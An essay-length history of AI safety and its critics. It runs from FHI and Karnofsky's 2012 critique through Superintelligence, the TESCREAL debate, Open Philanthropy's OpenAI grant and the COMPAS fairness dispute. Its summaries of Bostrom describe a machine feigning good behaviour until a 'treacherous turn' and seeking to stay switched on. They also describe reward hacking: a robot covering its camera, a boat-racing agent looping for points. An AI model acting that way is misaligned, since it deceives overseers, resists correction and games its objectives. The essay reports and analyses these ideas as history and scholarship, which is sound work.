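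This answers only part of the objection. The chance that the world is in danger may be large, but a donor has to act on the chance that a particular gift averts the danger, which may be minute. If a gift lowers the risk by one in a billion, it saves seven living people in expectation. That may still be a good use of money, but the donor has to compare it with buying malaria nets. For the gift to beat every alternative, the donor also has to count the 10¹⁶ possible future lives.

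Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the institute's supporters he met relied primarily on the claim that even an "infinitesimal chance of success" would make it the best charity. Its leading figures disowned that argument. Ozy Brennan, defending these movements in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, denies that any significant number of people have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance, and observes that philosophers in these circles treat Pascal's mugging as a paradox to solve. Both accounts can be right, because Brennan is writing about how likely people think the danger is, while the supporters Karnofsky met were talking about the chance of preventing it.

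### Oxford, Cambridge and LessWrong

In 2005 Bostrom became the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. The money came from James Martin, a writer and consultant on computing who gave the university about $100 million for a school to study the problems of the century. FHI received a small share and started with a handful of researchers. Oxford's name probably helped the subject more than the money did, because a philosopher there could publish on human extinction without first having to explain the subject's connection to the Extropians.

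FHI also sponsored Overcoming Bias, a blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing in 2006 about errors of reasoning. Yudkowsky had found that people kept rejecting his arguments about AI for what he considered bad reasons, so he decided to teach reasoning first. In 2009 his essays became the basis of the forum LessWrong. People worried about AI developed a shared vocabulary there, and many others joined them, mostly young programmers and students who had come for the essays on thinking. Tallinn, who read the forum, went on to meet Yudkowsky and gave his institute more than $600,000 over the following decade.

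Tallinn also brought the subject to Cambridge. While sharing a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011, he told the philosopher Huw Price that he thought he was about as likely to die because of AI as from cancer or heart disease. In 2012 the two men and Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, with close to $200,000 from Tallinn. By then two old universities were lending their authority to a concern that twelve years earlier had been discussed mainly on an email list. A few wealthy individuals had made this possible by funding academics who already took the risk seriously.

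Effective altruism began separately. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, traces it to GiveWell, which Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to measure how much good a charity does, and to Giving What We Can, which William MacAskill and Toby Ord started at Oxford two years later. Both focused mainly on global poverty. Anyone who compared charities by results was bound to come across Bostrom's argument, and GiveWell's readers kept asking it to evaluate the Singularity Institute.

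### The AAAI panel

AI researchers had also examined the question. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975. Their interim report that August recorded "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about a large-scale loss of control over machines. The panel still wanted more research on understanding and checking the behaviour of complex systems, and it discussed nearer-term problems such as criminal use and legal liability. It also suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

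The report is good evidence of what leading researchers believed, but weaker evidence that they were right, because it gives very little of the panel's reasoning. The panel had some interest in reassuring people, just as the Singularity Institute had some interest in alarming them. Scepticism about an intelligence explosion also did not mean that experts thought human-level machines were centuries away. Pueyo cites a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave even odds of such machines by 2040. Many respondents came from conferences on general AI, so the survey probably overstates how widely the field shared this expectation.

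In Haas's terms, the people who held the belief had little recognition as experts. The recognised experts did not share it, so a government that asked for advice in 2009 would have heard that there was not much to worry about.

### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky spent longer on the question than the panel did. In GiveWell (2010), he first concluded that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at them, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong place to give. He then interviewed its staff and asked for everything the institute was doing. According to the notes in Karnofsky (2011), the first item listed was a plan to assemble experts on topics such as nutrition.

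In his exchange with Tallinn a few months later, he compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone had built a computer. Tallinn answered that he felt like someone with a terminal disease, for whom working on a cure too early is much better than doing nothing. Later in the call he compared the work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, doubted the bomb comparison. He said there might be no bomb, or the steps people took to defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

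Karnofsky (2012) posted the full critique, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, on LessWrong in May of that year. He began by supposing that the institute had built a superintelligence and had a proof that it was friendly, which a hundred of the world's ablest people had checked. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the institute switched it on. The proof or the definition of safety might contain an error, or the machine's picture of the world might be wrong in a way that showed only later. Cryptographers had made such mistakes for decades, and they at least could correct them afterwards. More broadly, he argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

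His best-known objection was that the institute had ignored a safer design. Google Maps is better than any person at planning routes, but it has no wish to get you anywhere. Karnofsky set out the difference in two steps:

1. Calculate which action, A, would maximise some quantity, P, given the data, D.
2. A tool then reports A to the user, with its likely consequences. An agent carries A out.

As long as programmers can separate the steps, they can leave out the instruction to act. Such a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, and it could help people work out how to build a safe agent later. He thought that most software already worked this way and that the institute was steering people towards the more dangerous design.

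He also doubted that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would matter. He thought specialised programs might change the world beyond recognition before general AI arrived. Or the ideas of intelligence and Friendliness might merge, since programmers usually count a program as intelligent only when it does what they want. He put the chance that the institute's framing of the problem would come to look irrelevant at more than 90%.

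The rest of Karnofsky's criticism was about competence. The institute claimed special insight into rationality but had few achievements to show for it, and it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky had heard people cite Thiel as an impressive supporter, but he could find no statement in which Thiel endorsed the institute's specific arguments, and Thiel seemed to favour faster innovation in general. Thiel may have donated simply because he liked the conferences, so his donations alone don't show that he shared the institute's beliefs.

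The institute largely accepted the complaints about its competence. Luke Muehlhauser, its new director, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. He wrote in the comment thread on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that when he telephoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

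Supporters disputed Karnofsky's argument about tools. Tallinn had already argued that a tool is unstable, because anyone can connect it to a short program that asks for the best action and then performs it. Karnofsky had replied that connecting Google Maps to your car is neither easy nor tempting. In the comments, a systems administrator said he did much the same thing for a living. He writes a program that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, he lets it act without him. Another commenter noted that a user may carry out a long and clever plan without understanding it, so that the tool acts through the user. A third argued that calling a program a tool doesn't make its mathematics any easier to get right.

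The administrator more accurately predicted how AI would be used. Companies have since connected language models to browsers, email and code, largely because customers would rather have the work done than get advice about it. But Karnofsky was closer on how capable systems would arrive. They developed from programs trained to predict text, and nobody wrote an explicit goal for the world into them.

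In early 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), after selling its old name and its conferences. That October, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI's staff described research workshops, work on mathematical logic, and a list of open problems that Yudkowsky planned to write up, perhaps on Facebook. Karnofsky had never dismissed the cause itself, calling extinction risk reduction a promising area for philanthropy, and he later made grants in the field.

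### The TESCREAL thesis

Two critics of this network, Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, gave it a single name in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Gebru is a computer scientist known for work on bias in AI, and Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect and welcome the Singularity, and cosmists want to settle space and re-engineer it. According to a page of the same title from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, old prejudices persist in the movement, and its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

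Much of the evidence is overlapping membership. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation between the two, Torres said that they needed the acronym because the same names appeared in every movement it covered. Bostrom was an Extropian, a transhumanist and a founder of longtermism, and FHI shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The overlap extends to the companies. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, wanted to build superintelligence. In 2010 they met Thiel through the Singularity Summit, which was run by an organisation that warned about superintelligence, and he became one of their first investors.

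The link to eugenics is Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Torres distinguishes an older eugenics, which tried to control who had children, from a newer one that would improve people through genetic engineering and other technology. Transhumanists defend the newer kind as a matter of free choice, but Torres doubts that people would remain free to choose.

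In 1996 Bostrom sent the Extropian mailing list a message that called Black people less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023, and Torres examined the message in *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig. Bostrom's 2002 paper, which defined the field's central term, "existential risk", includes "dysgenic pressures" in its list of such risks. This is the old eugenicist fear that less intelligent people will have more children. Bostrom didn't think it a serious danger, partly because he expected genetic engineering to arrive first.

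The overlap is real, and so is some of the ancestry, but the inference from them to present aims is weaker. Huxley's views help explain what companies want today only if they were passed on and still affect decisions. A racist message from 1996 is evidence about its writer and about what his mailing list tolerated. It doesn't explain why a company trains a larger model in 2024, since the prospect of profit would explain that just as well. The worry about control also has older sources outside the bundle. Wiener reached it without transhumanism or a theory of future generations.

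Brennan grants that Yudkowsky, who wants AI research stopped, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants it to go faster, share premises that outsiders find strange, such as that minds descended from ours should spread through space. But Brennan objects that people can share premises without sharing all their beliefs, and that Torres writes as if anyone who held one of the seven views held them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years will put it ahead of climate change whether or not they are a longtermist. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* argues that this form of argument could discredit any view, because a critic can always invent a set that contains it along with some bad ones.

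That last objection goes too far, since the seven movements share members, offices and donors, and a historian has good reason to group them. Brennan's objection is harder to answer. Globaia, which hosts a summary of the paper, points out that the paper's claim is about the ideologies driving the race to AGI, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies. This protects the thesis from Brennan's counterexamples but makes it harder to test, because if people can serve an ideology they have never heard of, we need evidence of its influence other than their awareness of it.

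In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro draw on Gebru and Torres to argue that AI safety leaves out racism because of its intellectual roots, not by accident. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, overtaking ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in the title or abstract and none named Black communities. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, against 78% of ethics papers.

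These counts document a large gap, and Silva stated in advance which results would have contradicted the paper's expectations. But some of the gap results from how the papers were sorted. Each paper could go into only one class, and the definition of ethics included discrimination while the definition of safety did not, so a paper mainly about racial bias would have counted as ethics whoever wrote it. The counts also can't separate the effect of the field's intellectual ancestry from other causes, such as a division of labour between conferences or what funders ask for. A better test would compare safety researchers who came through LessWrong or effective altruism with those who came from ordinary computer science. If both groups ignore race equally, the Extropians' influence is probably not the reason.

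## Academic acceptance and the first large grants, 2014 to 2018

Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman chaired the 2009 panel at which leading AI researchers doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. In January 2015 they helped organise a conference that included a three-hour session on the subject, with Yudkowsky as a panellist. Horvitz and Selman also signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", as did the founders of DeepMind and many of the best-known people in machine learning.

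Since 2009, neural networks had begun to work well. One won the main contest for recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin in 2012, and in January 2014 Google agreed to pay several hundred million dollars for DeepMind, which had no product to sell. In July 2014, Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the longest and most careful statement of the worry about AI so far.

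### *Superintelligence* and its reviewers

Good's argument assumed that improvements to a machine don't shrink too quickly. Bostrom restated this assumption as a ratio, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). Once the machine does most of the work on itself, the effort grows along with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a constant rate. Bostrom thought the explosive case more likely, but nobody had measured recalcitrance.

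If progress is explosive, the first project to succeed may get so far ahead that nobody can oppose it. What happens next depends on the machine's goals. Bostrom argued that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence (the orthogonality thesis), so a brilliant machine might want only to make paperclips. He also argued that almost any goal gives a machine reason to stay switched on, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources (instrumental convergence), so it could destroy people without hating them. While still weak, such a machine would have reason to behave well, so good behaviour in tests proves little. Bostrom called the moment when it stops pretending the "treacherous turn".

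Much of this depends on the speed of progress. If it takes decades, several groups will probably have comparable machines, and people can learn from smaller failures. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, recommended the book in 2015 without endorsing all of it. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that chess programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. A machine with a flawed goal might also do something useless instead of dangerous, such as hacking itself to set its score to the maximum.

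The philosopher John Searle, reviewing the book in the *New York Review of Books*, objected that computers have no desires or motives, so they can't want to harm us. Samuel had made much the same argument to Wiener. It doesn't answer Bostrom either, because his paperclip machine only has to select actions that lead to more paperclips. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made the more interesting objection that Bostrom exaggerated how hard it is to give a machine some ethics. Davis suggested picking a group of admirable people, all of them dead so that the machine couldn't manipulate them, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. A superintelligent machine that had read their biographies would know what that ruled out. Bostrom's view was that a machine could know this and still not act on it, and nobody in 2014 knew how to ensure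 that it would.

Open Philanthropy looked for the strongest critics of concern about AI risk in *The Myth of AI*, an Edge.org discussion begun by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. It found their arguments largely unconvincing and agreed with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, that many of them had attacked the wrong scenario. The worry was about machines that faithfully pursue a badly specified objective, but these critics argued against conscious machines with hostile feelings. Lanier had also complained that treating AI as a creature hides the people it depends on, such as the translators whose work trains translation software. That complaint gives no reason to think advanced machines are safe, so a funder looking for such reasons could easily pass over it.

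### Puerto Rico and the Musk grants

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and it held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could repeat a speaker's remarks without permission. According to the programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), one of the four main sessions covered the intelligence explosion, and the others covered the economy, the route to human-level AI, and law and ethics. A researcher could therefore attend without seeming to endorse Bostrom. The eleven members of the scientific committee included DeepMind's three founders. Tallinn helped pay for the event.

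CSER, the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded, reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that more than seventy people had signed the open letter by 11 January. Over 8,000 eventually signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three leading figures in neural networks. On LessWrong, *Slides online from The Future of AI* looked forward to "another extraordinary year for AI risk concerns going mainstream".

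Open Philanthropy had paused its own inquiry when it heard about the conference, and it sent staff. Afterwards it could not tell how many signers thought that loss of control was a problem worth working on. It reasoned that if they did, the problem should be taken more seriously, and if they didn't, they had signed without much thought, which suggested that the people best placed to examine the risk were neglecting it. It saw that neglect as a reason to prepare too. Neglect may justify paying somebody to examine the question, but it isn't evidence that the danger is more likely, and a funder who treats either answer as a reason to prepare won't learn much from asking.

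On 15 January Musk, who had attended, gave the institute $10 million for research. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reprints his remark: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Nearly 300 teams applied for a total of about $100 million. In July the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million, of which Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000.

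Three of the projects tried to get machines to infer what people want by watching them. MIRI received money to study superintelligent systems, and other grants covered the economy, human control of weapons and a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy. Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, won a grant to study how a system can detect situations its designers did not anticipate. Manuela Veloso, a past president, won one for robots that explain their decisions.

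The first signers added their names to the letter before Musk announced any money, so the grants can't easily explain their support. The money better explains why hundreds of teams submitted proposals within months, though some had probably been doing similar work under other names.

Academic acceptance of AI safety remained partial. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and about a fifth replied. Of these, 48% wanted society to give research on AI's risks a higher priority and 12% wanted a lower one. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Yet David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment and the people worried about extinction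 as "very fringe". The article appeared in Transformer, a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. Researchers seem to have accepted safety as a topic while keeping their distance from the people who had raised it.

### From the end of the world to a cleaning robot

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper for people who train neural networks. Compared with *Superintelligence* and the 2015 letter, it described a smaller danger, drew on different evidence and proposed a narrower remedy.

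The danger in *Superintelligence* is that a machine takes over the world and everybody dies. The letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has only "potential pitfalls", and the words "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not appear in it. The research agenda attached to it does discuss an intelligence explosion, but only after unemployment, liability, weapons and privacy. Amodei and his co-authors wrote about "accidents", by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Their main example was an office cleaning robot that can go wrong in five ways:

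- It knocks over a vase because the shortest route goes through it (negative side effects).
- It covers its camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
- It can't ask about every object, so it has to learn from very little feedback what counts as rubbish (scalable oversight).
- While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It brings habits it learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

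Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, connect these problems to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, matching side effects to the paperclip machine and scalable oversight to the supervision of a superintelligence. The resemblance is real, and it extends to the agenda behind the letter, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) later published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible keeps emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt. In all three texts, a machine follows its instructions but doesn't do what anyone wanted, as in Wiener's bottle factory. But *Concrete Problems* mostly leaves out rapid self-improvement and the treacherous turn, the steps by which such a mistake leads to human extinction rather than a broken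 vase, so someone could accept all five problems and still think Bostrom's conclusion absurd.

Bostrom relied mainly on thought experiments and analogies, along with surveys of expert opinion. Russell and colleagues started from the chance that researchers would succeed in building machines that outperform people at most mental tasks. They argued that few researchers would confidently call that chance negligible, given how badly such predictions had turned out before. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. They also compared a modest investment in research to home insurance, which makes sense even if a fire is unlikely. Rutherford's mistake is a fair warning against confident denial, but experts in AI had more often erred in the other direction, as Good did in his prediction for 1978.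 The insurance comparison is also weaker than it looks, because insurers know how often houses burn down.

For each problem, *Concrete Problems* proposed experiments that any well-equipped laboratory could run, though it reported no new results. Soon afterwards, in December 2016, OpenAI described an example of one of these problems. It had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and the program found a lagoon where it could drive in circles hitting the same targets. The program scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

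Bostrom wanted people to solve the control problem before anyone built a superintelligence. He also wanted society to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but proposed no law to do this. The letter asked for research in economics and law as well as computer science. Russell and colleagues acknowledged that a technical proof can show that a program will meet its requirements if its environment satisfies certain assumptions, but cannot show that those requirements are what we want. Karnofsky had made nearly the same objection to the Singularity Institute in 2012. *Concrete Problems* mentioned fairness, privacy and economic policy but left them to others and dealt only with better ways of training machines.

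This change was partly tactical, and participants came close to saying so. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2016 essay, Karnofsky argued that work on near-term technical problems could help build a community that would later face the larger risks, and that building one would be hard "in the absence of concrete technical challenges". He also feared that pushing research without support from leading figures in machine learning would make people take the subject less seriously. Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*, advised Open Philanthropy around this time, so they very likely knew about these concerns.

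There is also good evidence that they meant what they wrote. They said they left out the extreme scenarios because these lead to speculative discussions that lack precision, and Amodei had voiced similar doubts in the 2011 call with Tallinn, before there was much money or prestige to gain. In 2015 he and Steinhardt already recommended work on systems that cope with changed surroundings and detect when they might be wrong. In 2017 Amodei and Christiano, with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked more like one. This was an attempt at scalable oversight, and companies later used descendants of the method to train chatbots. If the five problems had been only a way to make the subject respectable, the researchers would have had little reason to spend years on them.

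### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Karnofsky, who ran it, had predicted in 2012 that the Singularity Institute's framing of the problem would come to look irrelevant. In 2016 he announced that he would make AI a major priority. He judged causes by their importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how few others are working on them) and tractability (whether money can help).

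The case for the cause's importance depended on the prospect of "transformative AI", which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance of it within twenty years, and was much surer that the chance was at least 1%. He worried about accidents and about misuse, for example by authoritarian governments or terrorists. He did not think a catastrophic accident very likely, but he thought the stakes were high enough for the risk to matter anyway. The cause was neglected because few people trained in machine learning worked on these risks and, with Musk now occupied with OpenAI, Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

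His main doubt had long been whether the problem was tractable. He used to think that AI would change so much that early technical work would be useless by the time anyone needed it. He changed his mind because he now gave some weight to short timelines, on which existing methods might still matter, and because conversations with researchers had persuaded him that there were open problems worth studying regardless of when advanced AI arrived.

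These criteria also led Karnofsky to leave aside inequality and unemployment. He thought automation might worsen both, but he expected this to happen gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. These are reasonable grounds for one donor with limited staff, but when the field's main donor applies them, the field does little work on jobs.

He listed the weak points himself, including the risk that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might form an "echo chamber". To check, his staff asked 35 AI researchers for conversations, looking especially for sceptics, and 25 agreed. The staff met less opposition than they had expected. But the check was limited, because most of the researchers they spoke to had not thought much about the subject, and a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

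Open Philanthropy made the largest early grant, to a new centre at Berkeley led by Stuart Russell. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) puts the grant at $5.5 million, out of about $7.5 million that Open Philanthropy had given to the cause by then.

### OpenAI and the board seat

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. (The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.) That December they launched OpenAI as a non-profit with pledges of $1 billion. Musk said the best defence against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI.

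Altman's plan for OpenAI was a policy for a dangerous technology, although no government had adopted it. Like Vinge in 1993, Altman assumed that nobody could prevent the research, and hardly anyone with influence had tried. He also assumed that adding another well-funded developer would do more to make the outcome safe than to speed up development. The plan relied on OpenAI remaining a safe developer when the work became expensive, which its non-profit status was supposed to ensure. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise more money.

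People worried about catastrophe most disliked OpenAI's plan to spread AI widely. Bostrom told *Wired* that if a button could do bad things to the world, you wouldn't want to give it to everyone. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, privately agreed within a month of the launch. In an email that OpenAI published in 2024, he told Musk and Altman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant sharing the benefits but not necessarily the science.

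Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) mentions the same disagreement over distribution and reports that it had since faded. The page announces a three-year, $30 million grant, four times what Open Philanthropy had given to the whole cause by the previous autumn. OpenAI had asked for help with safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee safety and governance.

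Open Philanthropy made the grant mostly to get a seat on OpenAI's board. It argued that if transformative AI came soon, the organisations building it would matter far more than those that only studied its risks, and that someone concerned with safety should take part in their decisions. On this reasoning, a small chance of great influence was worth $30 million. OpenAI could also give safety researchers jobs and lend their subject some legitimacy.

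The page ends by disclosing personal ties. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure was unusually candid, but it doesn't show how much the ties affected the decision. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers' views to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the two most suitable organisations, and two of those advisers worked at OpenAI.

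Hoffman (2017) argued against Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. The grant was 3% of the billion dollars pledged to OpenAI, so he reasoned that OpenAI must want something other than the money, most obviously the endorsement of a funder that many effective altruists trusted. In the comments, he argued that if the money was too small to matter, Open Philanthropy had lent its reputation to a company it might need to criticise, and if it did matter, the grant was speeding up an organisation that he thought increased the risk. Other commenters replied that OpenAI hardly needed the endorsement because it already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and that pledged money is not the same as money received.

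The commenters were right about the pledges. OpenAI said in 2024 that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. The grant was therefore more than a fifth of its donations, which makes the second half of Hoffman's dilemma the stronger one. Defenders of the grant have since argued that OpenAI would have existed without it and would have turned to commercial investors sooner. Little is publicly known about what Karnofsky achieved on the board, so the benefit is hard to weigh against either drawback.

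### What counted as reasonable

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, this time at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. It drew up 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of those attending. They included shared prosperity, privacy and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons, and they called on developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. They also called for planning for existential risks, which the 2015 letter had not mentioned, "commensurate with their expected impact". Altman, Hassabis and Musk signed the principles, but nobody was responsible for checking whether signers followed them. In 2018 the California legislature passed a resolution supporting the principles.

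The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had gone further. In 1974 some of them had asked colleagues to suspend certain gene-splicing experiments, and most had complied. The meeting let much of the work resume under containment rules, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made such rules a condition of its grants. The agency could enforce them because it funded much of American biology. By 2017 companies were paying for much of the leading work in AI, and no public funder could impose rules on them in this way.

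Thousands of AI researchers signed a second letter from the Future of Life Institute, published in July 2015, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Unlike a limit on developing more capable AI, such a ban would have left most of the signers' own work unaffected.

Open Philanthropy thought in 2015 that "advocating for regulation would be premature", because people understood neither the risks nor the options well enough. Karnofsky added a year later that regulation could slow down systems that did considerable good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He was willing to fund independent analysis of regulation even if the analysis only argued against it. Researchers in AI ethics were by then documenting harms from systems already in use, and they would have disputed the claim that such systems posed few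 risks.

Musk was an exception. In July 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a rare case in which they should regulate before something went wrong. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, who had spent his time in office removing regulations, replied that he was surprised to hear someone propose rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. One exchange can't show which policies were politically acceptable at the time, but Ducey, at least, felt no need to take up the idea, even from a businessman as famous as Musk.

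Work on policy therefore developed mainly as research. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) divided the subject into misalignment risks, about whether machines do what we want, and strategic risks, about how governments and other powerful actors respond to them. Dewey, a co-author of the 2015 agenda, had worked at Bostrom's institute and now ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme. At Oxford, the political scientist Allan Dafoe studied the strategic risks. His *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, published by Bostrom's institute in August 2018, covers the likely course of the technology, the politics among firms and states, and the institutions we would want if we could choose them. Pueyo had objected that the literature treated superintelligence as a technical challenge and not a political one, and the agenda partly answered this objection. Dafoe worried about mass unemployment,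 oligopoly, robust totalitarianism and a race in which rivals sacrifice safety. He asked how such a race might be avoided or ended, but left the choice of any binding limit to later research.

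## AI ethics as a rival account of the problem, 2016 to 2021

In May 2016, the month Karnofsky made his case for preparing for transformative AI, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of software that American courts were already using to predict who would commit crimes. It examined one such program in Broward County, Florida. It opens with Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old who, with a friend, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80. The program rated her high risk. It gave a low rating to Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and had already served five years for armed robbery. Two years later, Borden faced no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

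After seeing the scores of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower, a Wisconsin judge threw out a plea deal for a year in the county jail and sentenced him to two years in prison. After the program's creator testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, the judge cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given if he had never seen the score. Reporters could name people who had suffered this kind of harm and count the cases, unlike the harm Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about, which nobody had yet seen.

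### The COMPAS dispute

The program, COMPAS, belonged to the company Northpointe, which based its scores on 137 questions, none of them about race, and kept the calculation secret. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They checked whether the police had arrested each person for a new offence within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted 5 and above as "higher risk".

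For the 7,214 people with two full years of records, the results were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows. Northpointe replied that the third row was the right test because it shows that a higher-risk score means roughly the same thing whoever receives it, a property statisticians call predictive parity. Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had inflated the errors by counting medium scores as higher risk, but the gap remains when only high scores are counted that way.

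Both sides had their figures roughly right, and the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained how that was possible. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, relates the error rates by an equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of people scored as high-risk who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score wrongly flags, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

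To see why, suppose a score flags 60% of reoffenders in each of two groups, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group, 50 out of 100 people reoffend. The score flags 30 of them, so it must flag 50 people in all, and the other 20 are 40% of the 50 who do not reoffend. In the second group, 40 out of 100 people reoffend. The score flags 24 of them, so it must flag 40 people in all, and the other 16 are only 27% of the 60 who do not reoffend. In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

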